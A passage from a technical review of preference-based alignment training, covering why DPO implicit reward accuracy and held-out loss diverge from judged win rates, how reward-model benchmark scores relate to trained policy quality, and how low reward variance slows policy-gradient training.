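Suppose 80% of raters would choose A. The log of α/(1 − α) is 1.39, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives 13.9. The reference model's log-ratio was −25, so the best policy's log-ratio is −25 + 13.9 = −11.1, and B remains nearly 70,000 times more likely than A. The implicit reward is perfect here, since it scores A higher and predicts that 80% of raters will choose it. The policy would rank A first only if more than 92.4% of raters preferred it.

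Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate how well real models could have done. On AlpacaFarm, at the middle value of β they tried, Tulu 2's ideal ranking accuracy was 99%, but its actual accuracy was 42%. The ideal figure is probably too high, because they counted a unanimous vote by four people as if 99.9% of all raters agreed. Still, the gap is so wide that most of it must come from training that stops far short of the optimum.

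Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a broader claim on the same arithmetic. The usual justification for DPO is that it optimises the same objective as RLHF. They prove that this holds only if, for every pair in the data,

c < (true reward of the chosen answer − true reward of the rejected answer) / β

In the example, the right-hand side is 13.9 and c is 25, so the condition fails. They argue that in such cases DPO maximises the policy's gain over the reference model, not its absolute agreement with people's preferences. They define an undesirable region in which the policy favours the chosen answer more than the reference model did but still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The trained policy in the example is in this region because its log-ratio is −10, between −25 and 0.

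A policy may also be slow to leave the region, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.18 at the point the example has reached, and 0.08 by the time A catches up with B.

By Chen and colleagues' formula, though, DPO and RLHF are equivalent in the sense that they share the same best policy whether or not the condition holds, provided that the data contain the true shares of raters. When the condition fails, RLHF's best policy also puts B first. Yang and colleagues accept this and describe it as the right trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty. So the result isn't a reason to think that RLHF would have ranked the pair correctly. It does establish that a low DPO loss, or a high reward accuracy, measures improvement over a starting point that may have been poor.

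Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy, adding an extra margin to the loss so that the policy has to do more than beat the reference model. This raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% with plain DPO to 32.6%, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 26.6%. Judge models decided both win rates, and the extra margin changes training in other ways, so these results don't show that better rankings caused the gains.

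### What happens to the win rate during training?

To test whether higher ranking accuracy means better answers, Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model during DPO on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each checkpoint with the reference model's to get a win rate. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Then, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

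In a second experiment, the researchers varied the weight that the loss gives to the reference model's log-ratio, from zero to twice the normal amount. At 1.25 times the normal weight and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. The researchers suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model gains in its original training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive study of reward accuracy and win rate. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that apply different losses to the same implicit reward margin. IPO pulls every margin towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops increasing a margin once it passes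 a threshold. For each model size and method, they tried seven values of β and saved four checkpoints during training. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

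The KL divergence from the reference model was much more informative. As it grew, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell, with all three methods. With a weak KL penalty, most models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC. The curves were similar for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma 2 model trained on HH-RLHF.

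They fitted the curves with a formula that other researchers had found for explicit reward models:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises while d is small, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and then falls as the logarithm grows. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The study therefore supports the rise and fall in win rates more strongly than it supports this particular formula.

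Length was one thing the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the implicit reward of a model's own summaries from their length. Length explained more of the reward for small models and for models held close to the reference model. Correcting for length during training changed the curves but did not prevent the decline, so the models must have been exploiting something else as well.

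The study's finding of "no correlation" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both measures were computed on 256 prompts, so each has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, which is enough to hide a modest relation. The correlation can also miss a strong relation because the win rate rises and then falls. For example, if accuracy goes from 60% to 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% over five checkpoints while the win rate goes from 50% to 58%, 62%, 58% and 50%, the correlation is exactly zero, even though the win rate rises with accuracy up to the middle checkpoint and falls as accuracy increases after it.

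*Ultra-DPO* reports a similar pattern. It trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO at a range of KL penalties and used GPT-5.2 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the reference model. Accuracy on held-out human labels kept improving after the win rate had peaked.

They ran the same test with RLHF, using an explicit reward model and an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With RLHF, the reward score and the win rate rose together over the whole range they tried. Even so, DPO had the higher win rate when both policies were equally close to the reference model, and with tuned settings it averaged 84.3% against 81.6% for GRPO. RLHF's reward score and win rate also might not have kept rising together under harder optimisation.

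The paper attributes the contrast to where each method gets its feedback. DPO learns from human labels, but these cover only a fixed set of answers, which may no longer resemble the ones the policy generates. In RLHF, a reward model scores the policy's current answers, but its scores can be wrong.

Policies trained on fresh samples of their own answers can also have the opposite problem, writing good answers despite a poor implicit reward. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that policies trained on a fixed dataset were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing answers than policies trained on fresh samples. In *Ultra-DPO*, the implicit rewards of policies trained on fresh samples eventually agreed with human labels less than half the time. Yet with tuned settings, policies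 trained with the same methods beat the reference model in more than 80% of comparisons.

### Why can a low loss go with bad answers?

Reward accuracy and the DPO loss depend only on the two answers in each pair, while a model can write anything. Suppose there are just three possible answers to a prompt, one good, one mediocre and one nonsensical, and the data compare only the good one with the mediocre one. With β = 1, here are two policies that DPO might produce:

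| Policy | Good | Mediocre | Nonsense | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Policy P | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Policy Q | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.10 |

P and Q both have a reward accuracy of 100%. Q has much the lower loss, and it writes nonsense most of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that real training has the same weakness on a much larger scale, because a preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of all possible answers. They prove that under certain conditions, which conflicting labels can create, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to answers absent from the data. When they trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

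Sampling some of the answers from the policy itself helps, but it doesn't make the DPO loss equivalent to the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath note that the loss would then measure how well the implicit reward predicts the verdicts, while the win rate measures how often the policy wins. A policy's implicit reward could accurately predict that the policy's own answers will lose. In simulated settings where they knew the true preferences, they found policies with both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than others.

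The simulations matter because they involve no judge model. They show that a lower loss doesn't always mean higher quality, even when the verdicts are correct by construction, but they don't show how often this happens in a real training run.

### Would people have seen the same decline?

In the experiments from Chen and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and *Ultra-DPO*, people supplied the preference labels, but GPT models judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates. Accuracy and win rate therefore differ in who judges as well as in which answers are judged. If the GPT judge's preferences differ from people's, a policy could produce answers that people like more and still lose comparisons. In that case, the more accurate implicit reward would have led to better answers, but the win rate would not show it.

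This could explain some of the decline. When the DPO paper checked GPT-4's judgments of summaries, changing GPT-4's instructions could reverse which method it rated higher, DPO or PPO, while people preferred DPO. DPO also tends to make answers longer, so a judge that penalizes length more than the raters do might show a decline where their ratings wouldn't.

The whole pattern is harder to explain by disagreement between the judges and the human labels. The win rate rises with accuracy at first, so the judges and labels must roughly agree on the kinds of answers in the data. Win rate and accuracy separate only as the policy moves away from those answers, as you would expect from the three-answer example.

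*Ultra-DPO* also compares the implicit reward with a fixed judge, GPT-5.2, at five points in training. At each point, it samples two answers from the current policy for each of 1,000 prompts and checks whether the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 prefer the same one. Agreement fell from 60.3% to 54.6%, so the implicit reward became a worse guide to which of the policy's own answers GPT-5.2 would prefer. Part of the fall could be due to range restriction, if the policy's answers had become more alike in quality and therefore harder to rank.

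Researchers could settle the question with a fairly small number of human votes. They would have people compare answers from the checkpoint with the highest win rate and the one with the highest accuracy, without knowing which is which. If people preferred one checkpoint's answers 55% of the time, about 1,050 decisive votes would probably be enough to detect the preference. None of the three papers did this. The evidence that accuracy and judged quality diverge is strong, because it holds across several models, two human-labelled datasets and three judges. People would probably see the same decline in quality, but nobody has shown this directly.

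Whether answers improve also depends on what "better" means. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studies datasets in which the preferred answer often does worse on a separate criterion. In its pairs of model-written solutions to school maths problems, the preferred solution was the incorrect one 71% of the time. A more accurate implicit reward on such data would make the model's maths worse, even if nothing went wrong in training.

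Developers can run a proposed check before training with DPO. It adds up how much better the preferred answers are on the criterion in the pairs where they are better, then divides by the total of how much worse they are in the remaining pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make the model worse on that criterion, and this prediction was right on all six datasets tested.

### Choosing a checkpoint

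Choosing the DPO checkpoint that does best on held-out data, as is usual in machine learning, can miss the one that gives the best answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that stopping at the lowest held-out loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint, and that higher losses went with better win rates. *Ultra-DPO* shows the same problem in choosing a KL penalty, since the setting with the highest accuracy was past the peak in win rate.

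Accuracy can also stop rising while the answers are still improving. In *Ultra-DPO*'s training runs on different fractions of HH-RLHF, accuracy levelled off at about half the data, but the win rate kept growing well beyond that. A team that watched only accuracy might stop collecting human labels too soon.

How much a bad choice of checkpoint matters depends on the training settings. In one tuned DPO run in *Ultra-DPO*, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%, a difference far too small to detect with 1,000 prompts. The choice matters more when the KL penalty is weak and the policy can move far from the reference model, as in the runs by Rafailov and colleagues that performed best after a quarter of the data.

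*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out tasks such as airline bookings. It found that the sign of the chosen answer's implicit reward was more informative than either the margin or the accuracy. A negative reward means that training has made a correct response less likely.

This rule may not carry over to open-ended writing. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first got better as the chosen answers' implicit reward fell below zero, then got worse as it fell further. The difference may be that an agent often has one correct action, while a post has many good summaries, so a model can improve by producing ones that aren't in the data. The agents were also scored on completing tasks, not on human preference.

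Win rates can be monitored during training. Chen and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues and the *Ultra-DPO* team all measured them at intermediate checkpoints by sampling a few hundred to a thousand answers and paying for a judge. This costs more than computing accuracy, but much less than choosing the wrong model. The paper on held-out loss therefore goes too far when it rules out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can do this monitoring.

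Held-out accuracy is still worth computing. A value near 50% suggests that DPO has learned little from the labels, and while the policy is close to the reference model, a rise in accuracy usually comes with better answers. Once the policy has moved further away, the studies give no reason to prefer the checkpoint with the higher accuracy. A developer would do better to record the KL divergence at each checkpoint, compare new answers from several checkpoints against a fixed opponent, and collect human votes only on the two or three that perform best.

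## Do reward-model benchmark scores predict how good the trained model will be?

A team that needs an explicit reward model has dozens to choose from and can't afford to train a language model with each. Most teams therefore compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers where someone has already decided which answers are better. This helps only if training with higher-scoring reward models produces better language models.

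RewardBench (2024), the first widely used reward-model benchmark, has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The paper left the question of how its scores relate to the results of RLHF to future work. Several groups have since tested this for various benchmarks. They score a set of reward models, use each one to train a model or select answers, and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the trained models or selected answers.

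### Nine trained models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues had real users judge the trained models. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, with between 7 billion and 340 billion parameters. Each one trained its own copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena.
2. The reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring one became the chosen answer, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected answer. All nine reward models used the same random ranks.
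3. The researchers trained Llama on the resulting 8,000 pairs with DPO.

The nine trained models then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with the original Llama and two other Llama models for comparison. Visitors cast 12,190 votes.

The table compares the results with two scores from the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. Both are based on the benchmark's earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 well-known models. The first is the reward model's accuracy on individual votes, excluding ties. The second is the correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking.

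| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
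| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The Arena scores have a margin of error of about 10 points. The best reward model raised Llama's score by 38 points, which means the trained model would beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine trained models scored 2 to 6 points below the original, and the one trained with the largest reward model scored lowest. Those gaps are too small to show that training made the four models worse, but there is no sign that it made them better.

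### Which scores predicted the votes?

Frick and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on single human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy at picking correct solutions to problems in maths, code and other subjects was a weaker predictor, and maths was the most useful of the five subjects. The correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking predicted almost nothing, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

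Of the nine reward models, Skywork Gemma 27B came closest to people's ranking of the 20 models, with almost the same order. But it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and the model trained with it did no better than the original Llama. Averaging over thousands of answers can produce a nearly perfect ranking from a mediocre reward, as in the earlier example with twenty models. It doesn't help in training, where the reward model has to compare individual answers from the same model.

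The negative result for RewardBench may come partly from range restriction, because the researchers chose reward models that already did well on it. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to that benchmark.

The figure of 0.77 is very uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Raising the lower end to 0.67 would take about 90 reward models, each with its own training run and votes. The researchers also tried 12 measures across 12 domains, and the best of so many will tend to look better than it is. For the overall accuracies in the table, the correlation with the Arena scores is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models. These two share a developer, and four of the paper's authors worked on Athene. Their involvement doesn't make the votes suspect, because the votes were blind, but both models could have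 done well because of something they share other than accuracy.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. That explanation is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to show that the difference is real.

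Accuracy on human votes probably predicted Arena scores partly because both reflect voters' taste in style. A rule that always prefers the longer answer matches 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on correct solutions stayed the same.

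The study used one training run per reward model, so the margins of error account for variation in the votes but not for differences between training runs. It also used DPO on answers that Llama had generated before training. In PPO, the policy keeps generating new answers and is trained toward the ones that score well, which gives it more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Tests with a simulated true reward

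*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* covers both PPO and best-of-N, and avoids the cost of human votes by simulating the true reward. Its researchers trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured

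share of possible gain = (true reward after optimising the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start)

Suppose a policy starts with a true reward of 2. Training on the true reward raises it to 6, and training on the proxy raises it to 5. Training on the proxy then achieves 75% of the possible gain.

The proxy's accuracy, measured on RewardBench's answers with the true reward as the judge, correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different gains. The 90 combinations aren't independent, since they all come from the same ten reward models.

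If a proxy's mistakes were pure noise, accuracy would tell us almost everything. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. Then selecting answers with a higher proxy score raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the increase in the proxy, and this fraction depends only on accuracy:

real fraction of the gain = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

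If a proxy's mistakes are just random noise, about 35% of the gain is real at 70% accuracy, about 65% at 80%, and about 90% at 90%. In the experiment, some proxies were far from these predictions, so their mistakes weren't just noise. When one reward model served as the true reward, stronger best-of-N selection caused almost no decline in the true reward. With another, nearly every proxy eventually led to a decline, even though some were about as accurate as those in the first case.

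The researchers also looked for ways to make the test itself more predictive:

- **Harder pairs for harder optimisation.** For best-of-N, the most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good answer against a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers.
- **More answers per prompt.** Using five answers instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the number of comparisons to label stayed fixed, the extra answers gave no clear benefit for PPO.
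- **Matching the subject.** Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, but only 0.15 with PPO results on maths.
- **The policy's own answers.** Testing the reward models on answers from the model they would later train did not consistently help.

Calibration error barely predicted performance, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

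### Selecting answers and training on the score

The gap between best-of-N and PPO is much wider in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and the good one must score highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Scores are also lower because one mistake is enough to fail a prompt. A reward model that scores the good answer above each bad one 80% of the time would get only 51% of prompts right if its mistakes were independent.

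The sixth domain has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores.

For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. A program checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, and the researchers checked the maths answers by hand. The labels therefore aren't human votes. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the researchers' own, which fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

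Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They used it to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, then selected the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the quality of the selected answers at 0.87.

The conditions favoured a high correlation. Both tasks involve picking one answer from several, and the reward models ranged from very poor to very good. The researchers also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but so many of those answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little. The benchmark is therefore likely to be less predictive for a team working with a stronger model.

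For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks. It started at 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, normal training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on a different set of prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
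| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores is 0.72. When the three models that the researchers deliberately made worse with flipped labels are excluded, the correlation is −0.72.

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation is −0.26. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5, trained the best policy, which scored 60.7. The one with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, trained a policy that scored 60.2, ahead of five others. All nine policies scored within 1.2 points of each other, so there was little difference for a benchmark to predict, and much of it could be chance. Other benchmarks did no better. For the same nine reward models, accuracy on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations has a correlation of only about 0.12 with the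 PPO scores.

For this policy and these tasks, the benchmark was useful for ruling out a very bad reward model but not for choosing the best of the decent ones. Most of the tasks have correct answers, though, and people might have noticed differences between the nine policies that the task scores didn't show.

### When the reward model and policy come from different families

In the last row of the table, the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on RewardBench 2 and were the best at picking among Tulu's answers, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model, but their developers trained them differently from there.

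One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the starting model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu and Llama Instruct on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and for one pass through the data. PPO scores were 59.5 and 60.3 with the two reward models built on Tulu, and 56.4 with the one built on Llama Instruct. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove this gap. In best-of-16 selection, the Llama-based reward model did better, scoring 54.7 compared with 53.6 and 53.0 for the Tulu-based ones.

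Nobody has established why this happens. The Llama-based reward models were good at judging the answers Tulu wrote before training, so the problem probably starts when PPO pushes the policy towards different kinds of answers. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push Tulu towards a Llama-like style without improving its answers, but the researchers did not test this.

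The DPO study on Arena shows no such penalty. InternLM2 7B, which is unrelated to Llama, trained the third-best model, while the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B came sixth. All the training answers came from the original Llama, so the reward models never scored answers from a policy that had drifted. This is only weak evidence that drift causes the penalty, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Malik and colleagues tested a single policy, and only with reward models that split text into tokens the same way.

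They advise against simply downloading a high-scoring reward model. Instead, a team should use that model's training data and settings to train a reward model from the same family as its own policy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy also doesn't measure why a reward model prefers an answer. Some newer reward models are language models that write an assessment of two answers before choosing one. Suppose a user says their presentation went terribly, and one reply is kind and the other is cold. A reward model might choose the kind reply because it has bullet points. A benchmark would count this choice as correct, but a policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points.

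Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tried to measure how often reward models choose the better answer for the right reason. For every pair of answers in three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of why one was better. It used human raters' comments for HelpSteer3, but for the other two benchmarks it had only the label showing which answer was better. Gemini then checked whether each reward model's assessment identified the same decisive difference. The fidelity score is the share of pairs where the reward model got both the verdict and the reason right.

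Two of the reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, including 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. But the reasons given for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts failed Gemini's check, compared with 59% for RRM-32B. When the researchers used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, the reward rose in both runs. On outside benchmarks, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

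Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested this way, accuracy correlated with the policy's average benchmark score at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. The fidelity score correlated with that score at 0.92 to 0.96 (0.947 on HelpSteer3).

The gap between accuracy and the fidelity score narrows without RRM-32B, because the low correlations for accuracy depend on that one reward model. The published results fit a set of seven reward models. With RRM-32B removed, the correlations rise to between 0.65 and 0.81 for accuracy and fall to between 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on each benchmark, but six reward models are too few to show reliably that it is the better predictor.

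The researchers had also trained two of the seven to give reasons that matched Gemini's. These two had the highest fidelity scores and produced the best policies, so some of the correlation may reflect other effects of that training. Also, a written reason may not be what caused the verdict.

Still, the study includes a case where the reward model became more accurate but the policy did not improve. Training Qwen3-8B as a reward model to give correct verdicts, without checking its reasons, raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 57.6, while the policy trained with the original Qwen3-8B as the reward model averaged 58.1.

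The fidelity score works only for reward models that give reasons for their judgments, so it can't test an implicit reward or an ordinary reward model that outputs a single number. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations. Gemini's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on 53 cases. But its own reasons failed the fidelity check less often than any other model's, as we'd expect given that role.

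### A test with personal preferences

One unusual reward model also changed the result in Personalized RewardBench, which pairs an answer that suits a particular user with one that doesn't. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select answers from a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters) and to train it with PPO. A language model then judged how well the new answers met each user's wishes. This judge had agreed with the human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs.

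The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Neither is statistically significant, because with only six reward models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89, though Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. Both correlations were higher than those for the two older personalised benchmarks they tried, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

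InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six reward models and scored close to chance on questions about art, yet it came second in both tests. Leaving it out raises the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9, but there's no good reason to do so. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected one of the two most useful reward models.

The PPO results were also erratic. Training with one Skywork reward model raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered it on questions about society from 0.14 to 0.02, even though the reward model's benchmark accuracy was higher on society (72%) than on lifestyle (67%). The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point, and no accuracy test could be expected to predict such swings.

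### Why do the correlations differ?

| Study | What judged the results | Method | Reward models | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Human votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | Simulated true reward | Best-of-N | 10 | 0.75 |
| | | PPO | 10 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| | | PPO | 17 | 0.72 (−0.72 without three spoiled reward models) |
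| Lai and colleagues | Benchmark tasks | PPO | 7 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | AI judge with the user's criteria | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| | | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) |

Much of the difference comes from how widely the reward models vary in quality. A set that includes some terrible ones will give a high correlation even if the benchmark can't separate the good ones. The 113 reward models in the best-of-16 test covered a very wide range, while the seven in *R-Align* all had accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3. Developers usually choose among reward models that are already decent, so the results from narrow sets are closer to their situation, though also the noisiest.

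The method matters too, because PPO changes the policy, and the reward model then has to judge answers that the benchmark may not cover. Three of the studies each tested one set of reward models with both best-of-N and PPO, so the choice of reward models can't explain the gaps between the two methods. In two of them, accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. Ma and colleagues found the reverse, but with only six reward models, the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also doesn't measure training settings such as the KL penalty, or how widely the reward model's scores vary between a policy's answers, and both affect the results.

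Benchmark scores also predict final test results better when the benchmark and the final test measure the same thing. In the Arena study, both the benchmark labels and the final scores came from votes on the same website. In *R-Align*, two of the three benchmarks used human preferences, but half of the final tests were on maths, science and code. Training with one reward model raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark from 26.5 to 53.1 but lowered its score on a maths competition from 67.6 to 58.3. An average over such tests can hide an improvement in the quality that the reward model measures.

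None of the five studies had people judge models trained with PPO. The best evidence on human preference therefore comes from a single round of DPO, and the evidence on PPO comes from task scores, a simulated reward and an AI judge. Filling this gap would require several training runs per reward model, because the differences between decent reward models can be small, as the nine Tulu policies show.

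Until someone runs that study, a benchmark is most useful for ruling out bad reward models. A team could use it to draw up a shortlist, giving most weight to prompts like its own and to pairs in which both answers are good. It could then briefly train its own policy with each shortlisted reward model, using its actual training method, and have people compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. That comparison is important because in the Arena study, four of nine well-regarded reward models produced no detectable improvement over the original model.

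## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse model?

In one experiment with thirteen reward models, the most accurate one trained the policy with the lowest win rate. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used each reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A version of GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The most accurate reward model agreed with a simulated true reward on 86.4% of pairs, and its policy won 64.6% of comparisons. The least accurate agreed on 77.8%, and its policy won 76.9%, the highest of the thirteen.

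Each win rate comes from a single training run, so chance may have affected it, and GPT-4's judgments may differ from the simulated true reward's scores. By those scores, the model trained with the most accurate reward model ranked sixth, and the one trained with the least accurate ranked second. Apart from chance and differences in judgment, the way training uses rewards can also put an accurate reward model at a disadvantage.

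PPO, GRPO and similar methods, known as policy gradient methods, make answers that score above average more likely. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. Leaving out the KL penalty, a small training step changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − V(x))

where V(x) is the average reward of the policy's answers to prompt x. The logit hardly moves if the policy rarely writes the answer or if the answer's reward is close to the average. Reward accuracy measures neither of these things.

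### Reward variance

Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the better answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If their rewards are 0.501 and 0.499, the ranking is still correct, but the logit rises at a rate of only 0.0005, 500 times slower.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with the reward variance:

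reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − V(x))² over the policy's answers to x

The variance is 0.25 for the first pair of rewards and 0.000001 for the second. A reward model's scores can have low variance on a policy's answers even if they range widely overall. For example, most of that range may separate fluent answers from gibberish that the policy never writes.

An earlier paper, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any one prompt,

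size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (reward standard deviation)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answers in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to changes in its weights. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, this upper limit falls by a factor of 100.

A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training begins. The 2025 paper rules this out by showing that when the variance is low, the gradient also changes slowly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

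constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

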